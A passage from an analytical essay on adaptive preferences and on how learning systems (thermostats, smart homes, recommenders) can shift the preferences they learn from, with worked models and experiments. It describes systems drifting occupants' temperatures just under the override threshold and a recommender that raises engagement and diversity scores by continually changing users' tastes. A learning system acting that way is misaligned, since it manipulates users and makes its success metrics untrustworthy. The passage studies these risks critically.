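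Adaptation weakens reports of contentment as evidence of what suits people. Suppose that 19 °C suits half of all owners and that the other half would be better off at 21 °C. In the first week at 19 °C, 90% of the first half and 20% of the second say that they are content. The probability that 19 °C suits an owner who says so is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. After a year, the figure for the first half is still 90%, but 80% of the second half have adapted and say that they are content too. The probability falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%, only slightly above the 50% for an owner chosen at random.

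The contentment may be real in both groups, but it is no longer evidence of which temperature would be better for the owner. Sen's argument has no force against someone who thinks only the owner's contentment matters, since on that view there is nothing more to work out. Sen and Nussbaum reject that view because being well fed matters to people's lives whether or not they have learned to expect it.

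Many people who put up with bad conditions haven't adapted their preferences. A worker who takes the least bad of three jobs may still want a better one just as much. *Adaptive Preferences*, a study of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, contrasts theories that treat such acceptance as a failure of reason or autonomy with theories that say it can be a sound response to poor alternatives. An observer can therefore infer from people's choices how they rank the options they had, but not what they would choose if they had more.

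### Reflection, flourishing and testimony

The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences as rational. People constantly fit their aims to their circumstances, and it would be foolish not to. Someone too short for professional basketball who comes to love coaching has responded sensibly. Bruckner holds that a preference is worth pursuing if the person thinks about it and still endorses it. On this view, an owner who learns that the player dropped opera has a problem if they feel cheated, but not if they don't mind.

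Bruckner's test leaves the decision with the person, but their judgment may have adapted too. A woman brought up to believe that wives should eat last might think carefully about her preference for eating last and still endorse it. The test works best when reflection draws on something the shortage has not affected, such as memories of having lived differently or friends who live differently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes adaptive preference formation as people unconsciously fitting their choices to oppressive social conditions, and presents it as a hard case for theories of autonomy. Serene Khader thinks the debate has concentrated too much on autonomy. In *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* (2009), she argues that defining these preferences as non-autonomous picks out the wrong ones and gives public institutions poor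 guidance, and that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of what is good for people.

Khader developed the idea in a 2011 book. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader argues there that these preferences are a problem because they fail to lead to flourishing lives. The book treats oppressed people as agents making reasonable choices among limited options, and opposes accounts, including Nussbaum's, that in Khader's view portray women as mere victims of their cultures. Later, in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020), Khader criticised theories that make decent social conditions part of what autonomy is. Philosophers often appeal to autonomy to limit paternalism, so if oppressed people lack autonomy by definition, they lose that protection when others are most tempted to interfere.

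Khader's approach gives more guidance about heating than about music. Doctors know that very cold homes are bad for health, so a flat at 10 °C is a reason for concern even if its occupant is content. There is no comparable standard for judging a life without opera, and a company that invented one would mostly be imposing its own taste.

Even where a standard of welfare exists, outsiders can be wrong about what it implies. Disabled people often rate their lives more highly than non-disabled people expect. In a 1999 study by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, just over half of the people with serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that dismissing such answers as adaptation assumes what it is supposed to show. People adapt to good circumstances as well as bad ones, so an outsider who discounts a disabled person's contentment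 must already believe that disability is bad for people, and is discounting the best evidence against that belief.

This seems to me the strongest objection to the whole idea of discounting adapted preferences.

Non-disabled people have adapted their expectations too, in their case to life without disability. Similarly, years of district heating may have shaped a northerner's opinion that southern flats are unbearable as much as years without it have shaped a southerner's contentment. People who have lived in both conditions can compare them better, but their current tastes affect how they remember the one they left.

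### Whether a preference's origin can discredit it

Every taste has a causal history. People who grow up with rice tend to like rice, and would have liked wheat if they had grown up with that. Nobody thinks this makes their liking for rice defective. So a preference isn't defective just because the person would have wanted something else in other circumstances.

A preference's origin matters more when someone uses the preference to justify the conditions that produced it. If a landlord keeps flats at 13 °C and the tenants stop complaining, their silence is poor evidence that 13 °C was a good choice, because they might have stopped complaining at any temperature within a certain range. If the tenants ask for 13 °C, the landlord should still take that seriously as a statement of what they want now.

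It also matters whether a preference would have been different if the thing had been better or worse. A listener who tried several operas and came to dislike them was responding to opera. One who lost interest because no opera was on offer would have done so however good the operas were, so their indifference isn't evidence of whether they would enjoy one. This distinction doesn't settle whose wants a system should serve if the listener's earlier and later selves disagree.

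### When abundance creates wants

People can also come to want more when more is available. The students in Maceió who had air conditioning at work were far more likely to want it in a studio at a mild temperature, and the evidence from China suggests that comfort expectations rise faster than they fall. Elster discusses the industrial revolution as a possible larger-scale example. If it raised people's wants faster than their living standards, they could have ended up better off materially but more frustrated.

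The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in 1958 that if producing goods also creates the wants for them, then satisfying those wants does little to justify the production. Friedrich Hayek replied that the same reasoning would make literature worthless, since hardly anyone would want novels if nobody had written any. Hayek was right that the origin of a want doesn't make it unimportant. But Galbraith's argument still limits what we can infer from sales of a product, which can't show that people were worse off before it existed.

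Elster's test of freedom treats shortage and abundance differently. Someone with air conditioning can usually turn it off, so necessity hasn't shaped their desire for it, and the desire passes the test. Sen's argument applies to abundance as well as shortage. If contentment under deprivation understates a person's problems, complaints after years of plenty may overstate them. A refusal to go back doesn't prove that the new condition was better, despite what Nussbaum says about reading, because smokers don't want to go back either. Reading has a better claim to be an improvement because of what it lets people do, which is a judgement about its content.

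### Von Weizsäcker's ranking of improvements

This matters in practice to economists, who use preferences to judge whether a change makes people better off. The change may also alter those preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) compares this to measuring a table with a rod that changes length with the table, and asks when changing preferences can still give consistent results.

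In the theory, if someone keeps consuming the same basket of goods, their preferences settle into the ones that go with it. Preferences are adaptive if a person who prefers basket y to basket x when used to x would also prefer y to x when used to y. Likewise, a person who likes y at least as much as x when used to x must still do so when used to y. For example, if preferences are adaptive, someone used to living in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after getting used to living there.

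This is much broader than Elster's idea. It covers ordinary habits, doesn't require anything to be out of reach, and includes fixed preferences as a special case. Von Weizsäcker nonetheless sees a close relation between the two in an earlier paper, *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), because in both, people discount what they don't have.

An improving sequence is a series of baskets in which the person prefers each one to the last, judging by the preferences that go with the last. If such a sequence could return to its start, a person could feel that life was improving at every step and end up where they began. A summary of von Weizsäcker's *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) says that sequences never loop if and only if preferences are adaptive. That is too simple without further conditions, as an example in the 2013 paper demonstrates:

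| Basket the person is used to | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

These preferences are adaptive. For instance, a person used to A prefers B to A, and still does after getting used to B. Yet the same person would willingly move from A to B, then to C, then back to A.

To rule out such loops, von Weizsäcker adds three conditions. Preferences must be continuous, so that tiny changes don't overturn a clear preference. People must prefer a basket with more of everything. And two indifference curves from different sets of preferences must meet at no more than one basket. With more than two goods, a further condition guarantees that people can replace a detour with a more direct route. The proof assumes that preferences adjust fully after one period. If they adjust gradually, von Weizsäcker needs a stronger assumption, roughly that people never become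 less happy with a constant basket as they get used to it.

A second theorem gives the converse. If improving sequences never loop, and a person on a fixed budget always ends up buying the same basket whatever tastes they started with, then a fixed function V ranks all the baskets. V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when an improving sequence leads from x to y.

A small example with two goods shows how this works. Say a listener who is used to buying a₀ acoustic albums and p₀ pop albums a year scores any other combination of a and p by

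√a₀ × ln a + √p₀ × ln p

The more acoustic albums the listener is used to, the more weight acoustic music gets. Three example baskets are mostly pop (1 acoustic album and 16 pop), mixed (4 acoustic and 12 pop) and mostly acoustic (16 acoustic and 6 pop).

| Move | Change in score | Would the listener accept? |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly pop to mostly acoustic | −1.15 | No |
| Mostly acoustic to mostly pop | −8.69 | No |
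| Mostly pop to mixed | +0.24 | Yes |
| Mixed to mostly acoustic | +0.37 | Yes |

Whichever of the two extreme baskets the listener is used to, they refuse to jump to the other. But they can get from mostly pop to mostly acoustic in two steps, each of which they welcome. No series of welcome steps leads back, because every move the listener accepts raises

V = √a + √p

which is 5 for mostly pop, 5.46 for mixed and 6.45 for mostly acoustic. (This follows from the fact that ln t is never greater than 2(√t − 1).) So the ranking puts mostly acoustic on top, even though someone used to pop would reject it.

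The example also shows a weakness in judging a change by whether people approve of it afterwards. If someone forced the listener from mostly acoustic to mostly pop, the listener would get used to pop and then refuse to jump back. They would endorse their new position although V ranks it lower. Von Weizsäcker welcomes entrepreneurs who launch products that most people would have rejected and later come to value, but we can't tell those products from changes for the worse by later approval alone.

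It is also unclear whether V measures what is good for people. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people prefer an improving sequence to staying put, even knowing that their preferences will change along the way. Vanberg, replying in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds this plausible for learning the piano but not for alcohol or tobacco. Vanberg also points out that preferring a whole sequence is different from preferring where it ends. An economist who treats V as the truth could justify forcing people straight to the end, as a parent forces a child to practise. Vanberg argues that if what matters is that people make their own choices, nobody needs a single correct ranking.

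The theorems don't transfer directly to a thermostat, because people don't always want more warmth. A gradual change counts as an improving sequence only if the person prefers each step to the one before, and a lack of objection doesn't show that. A thermostat that lowers the temperature by amounts too small to notice doesn't meet this requirement, and could take its owner to a temperature they would never have accepted.

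Some people instead tire of whatever they have. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences anti-adaptive. Someone who always prefers the other genre could switch between pop and acoustic music indefinitely and report an improvement each time. A music service that counted those reports would appear to improve steadily.

### Choosing what to want

In von Weizsäcker's theory, preferences follow consumption automatically. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, suppose instead that people choose them, by adopting worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A person considering a new worldview weighs what the future would be like according to that worldview against what it would be like according to their current one. In symbols, the value of an outcome x is

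(1 − λ) × U(new worldview, x) + λ × U(current worldview, x)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the current worldview. Someone with a low λ has what Bernheim and colleagues call a flexible mindset.

For example, a listener could hold either of two worldviews. As an opera lover, the listener gets 10 from opera and 2 from acoustic music. As an acoustic lover, the listener gets 8 from acoustic music and 3 from opera. The listener starts as an opera lover, with λ = 0.5.

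If both kinds of music are available, the listener stays with opera, which is worth 10. Switching to acoustic music and the matching worldview would be worth only 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. But if the player offers only acoustic music, remaining an opera lover is worth 2 and becoming an acoustic lover is worth 5, so the listener switches. Any λ below 1 gives the same result, because the listener can't change the music and loses nothing by adopting a worldview that makes it more enjoyable.

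Suppose that opera comes back. Staying with acoustic music is worth 8, and returning to opera is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5, so the listener does not return. Only someone with λ below 2/7 (about 0.29) would. The temporary shortage has permanently changed the listener's taste for the worse, judged by the listener's original standard.

In their online appendix (2020), Bernheim and colleagues also prove a result about naive people, who wrongly expect to keep whatever worldview they choose next. If there are finitely many actions, and each action has one worldview that rates it most highly, such people stop changing worldviews after a finite number of switches. Each switch takes them to an action whose highest rating under any worldview exceeds the previous action's, so they can't cycle. The proof holds the available actions fixed, so it doesn't cover the opera lover, who fell from 10 to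 8 only because the player took opera away.

Another result in the appendix is that an intermediate worldview can serve as a stepping stone to a distant one. Without it, someone may resist the distant worldview for a very long time if it involves an action they currently find terrible. As in von Weizsäcker's theory, people may reach in stages a position they would have refused to adopt all at once. The people in these models mostly end up with a single worldview, though *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences* (2026) examines mixtures that last.

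The theory blurs Elster's distinction between sour grapes and character planning, because the listener adjusts to a shortage by choosing a more satisfying way to see things. It also undermines the reversal test. Someone who restored opera and saw no renewed interest might conclude that the listener had learned to dislike it or had never much cared for it. But the acoustic lover in the example would behave the same way after losing a taste for opera that would have lasted if the player had kept offering it.

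## What happens when a system learns from people it is also changing

If a music player stops offering opera and its listener stops wanting any, the listener's behaviour will seem to confirm that dropping opera was right. This is a closed loop, in which a system's outputs change the behaviour it learns from next. The system's imprint is the part of an observed preference that the system itself caused. Simple models can show how large an imprint might become and why the system could miss it, but researchers mostly choose the numbers in these models for convenience, so only measurements on real users could show how large it is in practice.

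### A thermostat that learns from silence

Imagine an occupant whose comfort temperature starts at 22 °C. This is also the occupant's baseline preference, the one they would drift back to if the thermostat stopped influencing them. Each week, the comfort temperature moves 0.3 of the way towards the room temperature and 0.1 of the way towards the baseline:

new c = c + 0.3 × (T − c) + 0.1 × (22 − c)

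where c is the comfort temperature and T is the room temperature. The occupant touches the thermostat only when the room is more than 0.5 °C away from c.

If the thermostat suddenly drops the room to 21 °C, the room is 1 °C below the occupant's comfort temperature, and the occupant turns the heating up. The occupant tolerates a sudden change only if it leaves the room between 21.5 and 22.5 °C. A thermostat that tested sudden changes would find the comfort temperature to within half a degree.

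Slow changes are different because the occupant adapts along the way. If the room stays at T for long enough, the two pulls cancel out and the comfort temperature settles at 0.75 × T + 5.5. This gives 20.5 °C for a room held at 20 °C, and 23.5 °C for one held at 24 °C. The gap is exactly 0.5 °C in both cases, so the occupant does nothing. A slow enough drift can therefore take the room anywhere from 20 to 24 °C without any adjustment, which means that a lack of adjustments is consistent with a range of four degrees instead of one.

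The system can lower the temperature fastest without provoking the occupant by keeping the room exactly 0.5 °C below the comfort temperature. The room is then at 20 + 1.5 × 0.9ⁿ °C after n weeks. The table compares this occupant with one whose comfort temperature is not pulled towards a baseline.

| Week | Room, with pull (°C) | Comfort temperature, with pull (°C) | Room, no pull (°C) | Comfort temperature, no pull (°C) |
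|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.5 | 22.0 | 21.5 | 22.0 |
| 10 | 20.5 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 20.5 |
| 20 | 20.2 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 19.0 |
| 30 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 17.0 | 17.5 |

Without the pull, the comfort temperature always catches up with the room, so silence fits any temperature at all. Real bodies do set limits, as they did for the workers in overcooled American offices. But the result depends heavily on how strong the pull is. The occupant tolerates slow changes of up to

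0.5 × (0.3 + pull) / pull

degrees on either side of the baseline. That is 2 °C for a pull of 0.1, 3.5 °C for a pull of 0.05 and 15.5 °C for a pull of 0.01. A thermostat's designer would need a good estimate of the pull to know what silence means.

Suppose the designer knows about the half-degree tolerance but assumes that the comfort temperature never changes. After months at 20 °C with no corrections from the occupant, the thermostat will estimate the comfort temperature at between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. This is about right for the occupant now. The thermostat's imprint is the gap of at least 1.5 °C between this estimate and the higher temperature the occupant would have found comfortable without it.

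Checking the inferred preference by suddenly returning the room to 22 °C could make the mistake look better supported. The gap would be 1.5 °C and the occupant would turn the heating down, which would appear to confirm a preference for a cool room. But if the occupant had put up with 22 °C for three weeks, the gap would have shrunk to about 0.3 °C and they would have been content there too.

The occupant doesn't override the thermostat anywhere in the range, so overrides provide no basis for choosing one temperature in it over another, and any other goal the thermostat has will determine the setting. A thermostat that also saves energy will end up near 20 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer, which are also the conventional fixed settings according to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026). This can happen without anyone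 intending to change the occupant's preferences, because the thermostat only has to make small changes and keep the ones that save money and draw no complaint.

The evidence from China suggests that people may get used to warmth faster than to cold. If the comfort temperature moved 0.3 of the way towards a warmer room but only 0.1 of the way towards a cooler one, the tolerated range would run from 21 to 24 °C. A designer who took the middle of that range as the occupant's preference would set the room half a degree too warm.

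### A simulated home that loses points for adjustments

In *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior*, Suman, Etemad and Rivest (2021) simulated a more detailed loop. Their smart home can raise, lower or maintain the temperature and humidity, and it gets a reward of −1 each time the simulated occupant changes either. The occupant also learns from rewards. It switches between resting, watching television and exercising, earns points for each, and loses points when it is uncomfortable.

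The home first learned from occupant A, the standard occupant. Suman and colleagues then tried it with three others, who differed in how much body heat they produced during each activity. Occupants C and D also had a narrower comfort range and got a reward, representing relief, for leaving an activity when they were uncomfortable. The table shows how many time-steps each occupant spent adjusting the temperature and humidity, and the total reward it earned.

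| Occupant | Body heat | Steps without the home | Steps with the home | Reward without the home | Reward with the home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Standard | 21 | 11 | 253 | 260 |
| B | Close to A's | 13 | 8 | 255 | 256 |
| C | Very different from A's | 26 | 36 | 264 | 197 |
| D | Close to A's | 22 | 26 | 255 | 201 |

The home helped A and B. C and D did worse with it and began to leave activities before finishing them. (At one point the paper describes D as doing better with the home, but its table shows the opposite.) C is strange because it produces more heat at rest than during exercise. D is more realistic, but it differs from A in both its comfort range and its reward for leaving, so the simulation can't show which of the two made D do worse.

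Suman and colleagues present this as a smart home changing human behaviour, though it can't change what the occupants find comfortable. Each occupant has a fixed range of acceptable scores on Fanger's scale, which doesn't shift with time spent in a cool room. The penalty for adjustments is therefore fairly harmless, since the main way for the home to avoid it is to provide conditions the occupant already likes. If the occupant adapted, the home could also avoid the penalty by slowly shifting the temperature to any point in a wide range.

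Suman and colleagues also put occupants A and B in the home together. B made more adjustments, and the home became biased towards B. If real systems behave like this, a person who quietly gets used to the temperature will have less influence over it than one who keeps complaining.

### Which comfort learners allow for adaptation

More recent systems have better sensors and more sophisticated learning methods, but most still treat comfort as fixed. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* describes a controller that keeps a record of recent overrides, with 1 when an occupant turned the system on, −1 when an occupant turned it off, and 0 when nobody did either. It also uses indoor and outdoor temperatures, the time of day, whether anyone is in, and the price of electricity. It has no variable for what the occupants have become used to, so a run of zeros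 looks the same whether they were always content or have adapted. Because the controller tries to reduce costs as well as overrides, the electricity price could end up determining what people get used to.

A controller could rely less on silence if it predicted comfort from measurements of people's bodies. Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, used data from 14 people who wore sensors for heart rate and skin temperature and reported whether they wanted to be cooler, warmer or neither. They trained a model for each person to predict these answers, then trained controllers whose reward was the predicted probability that the person wanted no change, minus penalties for large or frequent changes and for energy use.

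One of these controllers, which used a standard method called Q-learning, chose to do nothing about 98% of the time. Its choices matched people's recorded answers 69% of the time, but a controller that never did anything would have scored about as well, because most of the answers were "no change". A measure of agreement that allows for chance came out slightly below zero.

Ihianle and colleagues tested their controllers on recorded data, with a stand-in for room temperature, so nobody felt the effects of the controllers' choices. The comfort models also stayed fixed once trained. Apart from the sensor readings, the only history they used was the weather over the previous hour or eight hours. Tests like this can't show how strong a controller's imprint on people would be in a real home.

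People's answers can be unstable even over a short period. *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints* (Awalgaonkar, Bilionis and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers put six people in private offices, varied the temperature and periodically asked whether they wanted it warmer or cooler. They were trying to find each person's favourite temperature with as few questions as possible. Two of the six had no single favourite. One was happy anywhere from about 20 to 23.5 °C, and the other from about 23 to 27 °C.

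Some of the others gave answers that don't fit a fixed favourite temperature. One person was satisfied at 22 °C but later wanted it warmer at 22.5 °C. Another was satisfied at 23.5 °C and then, three questions later, found the same temperature too warm. These reversals could be due to noise, what the people were doing, or the temperatures they had experienced in between. Because the method assumes a single fixed favourite, it has to treat them all as noise. Awalgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that it can't follow preferences that change over time, and suggest repeating the questions each season. But after a season at temperatures the system chose, the new answers would partly reflect its influence.

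Only one of these recent systems includes a simulated occupant whose comfort adapts. Wang, Shi and Jones (2025), in *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, designed a program that uses the occupant's daily report of whether today was better than yesterday to pick the next day's settings. One simulated occupant cares only about comfort and prefers a cooler room when it is colder outside. Over two simulated months, the program made this occupant up to 23% better off than a standard controller did. A version that ignored the outdoor temperature did worse than the standard controller in several of its eight runs, so allowing for changing preferences can help.

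However, this occupant adapts to the weather rather than the indoor temperature, so the program can't influence how it adapts. The adaptive formula in ASHRAE's standard is also based on outdoor temperature. The simulated occupant also adapts far more than real people do. Part of its discomfort depends on how far the room is from 20 °C above the outdoor temperature. By that measure, it would want the room at 10 °C when it is −10 °C outside, and at 30 °C when it is 10 °C outside. In ASHRAE's formula, the same change in outdoor temperature changes the comfort temperature by less than a third as much.

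People also probably cannot compare whole days. Awalgaonkar and colleagues decided against asking for comparisons because changing an office's temperature took about half an hour, and by then people had probably forgotten how the old temperature felt. Even an occupant with a perfect memory might not reveal a slow drift. On the fastest path from 22 to 20 °C, the room is always exactly half a degree too cold, so an occupant who judges each day by how it felt at the time will not rate any day worse than the one before.

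### Three rules for how a taste changes

Models of recommender systems have gone further, because some of them let recommendations change the user. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that such models should start from effects that psychologists have documented. They describe each item by a list of numbers, such as how acoustic or how fast a song is, and each user by a matching list of how much they like each feature. To predict a rating, multiply each pair of numbers and add up the results. After every recommendation, the user's list changes according to one or more of three rules:

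- Mere exposure: the user's preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards the item, whether or not the user liked it.
- Operant conditioning: the preferences move towards the item if it was better than the user expected from past ratings, and towards its opposite if it was worse. The bigger the surprise, the further they move.
- Hedonic adaptation: the preferences move a fixed fraction of the way back towards a baseline, whatever the system recommends.

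The thermostat's occupant followed two of these rules at once, mere exposure at a rate of 0.3 and hedonic adaptation at a rate of 0.1.

Suppose a user starts with a liking of 1 for A and 0 for B, and a system with an exposure rate of 0.1 shows this user only B. Under the exposure rule, after n showings, the liking for A is 0.9ⁿ and the liking for B is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Showings of B | Liking for A | Liking for B |
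|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

After seven showings, the user prefers B. The system's ratings would climb from 0 to 0.52 and then to 0.88, as if it were getting better at finding what the user likes.

This result depends on the rule's assumption that liking for A falls every time the user sees B, which goes beyond the mere-exposure effect. Zajonc's experiments showed that people came to like what they saw, but didn't show that their liking for unseen things fell. If liking for A stayed at 1, liking for B would approach it but never overtake it. Under the rule, the user also never tires of B, even though liking rose and then fell in many experiments.

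A single rate is also unlikely to suit every situation. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment in which each extra showing of a made-up product raised its attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. When the showings drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the rise was only 0.03 points.

A baseline can protect the user, as it did with the thermostat, but only if the pull back towards it is strong enough. If the user's preferences also move 0.1 of the way back towards A each time, the likings for A and B both approach 0.5 and B never overtakes A. If they move back only 0.01 of the way, the rate that Curmei and colleagues use in their simulations, B still overtakes A on the seventh showing and ends up with about nine-tenths of the user's liking.

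There is little evidence that people's tastes are pulled back to what they were. Studies of hedonic adaptation are mostly about happiness, for example after a lottery win, and happiness can return to normal while tastes stay changed. Curmei and colleagues also cite a study in which people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and a minute into it, but that looks more like boredom with one song than a return to an older taste.

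For operant conditioning, surprise depends on the present rating minus a weighted average of past ones. The paper's formula subtracts them the other way round, which would make a pleasant surprise count as a disappointment. This is presumably a slip, since in the paper's text, preferences consistently move towards items that were better than expected.

Disappointments have more effect than pleasant surprises under this rule. Suppose a listener's liking for folk music is 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, the rate is 0.1, and the player puts on a typical folk song, which the listener rates at 0.6. If recent songs averaged 0.4, the liking rises by 0.008. If they averaged 0.8, it falls by 0.032, four times as much, because −1 is four times as far from 0.6 as 1 is. Curmei and colleagues point out this asymmetry and suggest that real users may not share it.

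### A recommender that gains by moving its users

Curmei and colleagues then simulated users who follow these rules. When users followed only the exposure rule, their final preferences depended on how the system chose its recommendations. Random recommendations left users close to indifferent. When a "greedy" system always recommended the item with the highest predicted rating, each user's preferences converged on an item that the system kept recommending.

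More accurate predictions would not prevent this, because a system can track someone's current taste without error and still have caused it. Curmei and colleagues repeated the simulations with a system that had each user's exact preferences at every moment, and got much the same patterns.

Users who followed the operant rule went through cycles of enthusiasm and boredom. A greedy system recommends something a user enjoys, so the user likes it more and the system recommends it again. The user's expectations rise until the item can no longer exceed them. A small disappointment then starts a decline that continues until the user has almost no preferences left. Eventually something else interests them. Curmei and colleagues know of no evidence for such cycles in psychology, and suggest that the cycles may be a flaw in the model.

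Their most worrying result concerns how companies evaluate recommenders. Two common measures are engagement, here the average rating, and diversity, or how evenly recommendations are spread across items. The usual way to balance them is softmax, a rule with the same form as the formula for noisy choice. It picks items with high predicted ratings most often but gives every item some chance. If users' preferences are fixed, no other rule achieves more diversity for the same engagement.

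Curmei and colleagues compared a softmax recommender with a "persistent" version that recommends only items in the direction its estimate of the user's preferences last moved. When preferences were fixed, the persistent version necessarily did worse than ordinary softmax. When preferences changed according to the exposure rule at a rate of 0.1, it did better on both engagement and diversity.

It did so by continually changing users' preferences. For example, it might lead a listener from folk to blues, then to jazz and soul, and eventually back to folk. The listener would like each kind of music while it was playing, so the ratings would be high, and the year's listening would be varied. A company that saw only those two measures would conclude that it had built a better recommender. Curmei and colleagues consider such deliberate changes to people's preferences arguably undesirable, though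 a listener might well enjoy them. Either way, the company couldn't use the two measures to tell a system that finds varied things a person likes from one that keeps changing what the person likes.

Curmei and colleagues did not fit any of these models to data from real users, and they don't claim that the models would fit. The models don't distinguish seeing an item from choosing to play it, and in them users have preferences even about things they have never encountered. Still, the models avoid some problems of earlier ones, in which a user's interest in one kind of content could grow without limit. Curmei and colleagues also criticise a 2021 simulation by Carroll and co-authors for using Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences without discussing whether it applies to people using recommender systems.

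### Getting tired of a song without losing the taste for it

A listener who skips a song after hearing it ten times in a week may only need a break from it. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2021) models this kind of satiation. In a "bandit" problem, a program repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the reward each one gives. In this version, an option's reward falls each time the program repeats it and recovers when the program stops choosing it.

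Each song has a fixed base value and a satiation level s, which starts at zero. Leaving out random noise, the model is

enjoyment = base value − λ × s

new s = γ × (s + 1) if the song has just played, or γ × s if it has not

where λ is how much satiation spoils the song and γ is how much of it carries over to the next period. Take a base value of 3, λ = 3 and γ = 0.5. Three plays in a row give enjoyment of 3, 1.5 and 0.75. After a break of three periods, the next play gives 2.67, and with a longer break it would return almost to 3.

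This gives a good reason for variety. Enjoyment sinks towards 0 if the player repeats that song forever, but settles at 2 per play if it alternates between two such songs. Liu and colleagues prove that when all the songs have the same properties, the best policy is to rotate through them, and that a program can do this just by choosing whichever song would be most enjoyable at that moment.

When the songs differ, that simple approach can fail, because it may be better to save a favourite for later. Suppose there are three plays left, λ is 1 and γ is 0.5. Song A has a base value of 3 and song B has a base value of 3.75. Choosing the most enjoyable song each time gives B, B and then A, for a total of 3.75 + 3.25 + 3 = 10. (A and B are tied by the third play.) Playing B, A, B gives 3.75 + 3 + 3.5 = 10.25.

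Enjoyment changes constantly in this model, but the base values that represent taste stay the same whatever the program plays, so the static-preference assumption still holds for them. The exposure rule makes nearly the opposite prediction about repetition. After seven plays of B in a row, Liu and colleagues' listener would be tired of B and ready for A, while Curmei and colleagues' user would have come to prefer B. Real listeners probably react in both ways to some extent, so a program built on either model alone would misinterpret some of their behaviour.

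The satiation model also takes a song's base value from the first play, when the listener can't yet be tired of it. If people are wary of unfamiliar music, as Zajonc thought, that value will be too low. The model can't correct this, because in it repeated plays can only lower enjoyment.

Liu and colleagues' program plays every item repeatedly before it starts to plan, to measure how quickly people tire of each one. If listeners also followed the exposure rule at a rate of 0.1, seven plays of B during this test phase would be enough to reverse the preference of someone who had liked only A, and the program would then plan around tastes that its own testing had changed.

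## Measured effects of recommenders and chatbots on taste

Many experiments on real people count what they play while a system is running, or ask how much they liked it. Few check what people want after researchers take the system away, which would be better evidence that a taste has changed.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

Some services show people a predicted rating for a programme and later ask them to rate it. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the prediction affects the rating. In the first of three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of 5. Most saw a made-up prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5, presented as the system's estimate of how that person would rate the show.

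| When people saw the prediction | Average rating, prediction of 1.5 | Average rating, prediction of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system "in its early stages of development" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode an average rating of 3.22. Among those who saw one before the episode, average ratings differed by 0.7 points, or about 0.7 standard deviations, between people shown a high prediction and people shown a low one. When the researchers described the system as unfinished, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

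A prediction that people saw only after the episode can't have changed how much they enjoyed watching it, but it moved their ratings almost as much as one they saw beforehand. So most of the shift probably arose when people were choosing a rating.

In the second experiment, 197 people watched shows that were new to them. A working recommender predicted their ratings, and the researchers raised or lowered some of the predictions by 1.5 points before displaying them. People who saw a raised prediction rated the show 0.40 points above the system's original prediction, and people who saw a lowered one rated it 0.12 points below. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved by an average of 0.35 points for each point the researchers had changed the prediction.

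On that last figure, someone who would have rated a joke 3 will rate it about 3.35 if the system predicts 4. The system's error then appears to be 0.65 points instead of 1, about a third smaller than it really is, and the system also learns from the inflated rating.

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues later found in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019) that how much a prediction shifts people's ratings depends on how the service displays it. The shift occurs partly because people answer on the same scale as the prediction, which again suggests that predictions change the ratings people give more than how much they like the show. The original experiments measured only stated liking, within minutes, and did not test whether people who saw a high prediction went on to watch more of the show.

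### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

Field experiments can show what people actually play. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed a two-week experiment that Spotify ran in 2019 on 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. For about half of them, a neural network chose the ten using their music history. The rest saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age group, gender and country.

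Personalisation raised the number of podcasts played per person by 29%, though only from about 0.08 to 0.10. The increase came from more people trying a podcast, and those who would have tried one anyway played slightly fewer.

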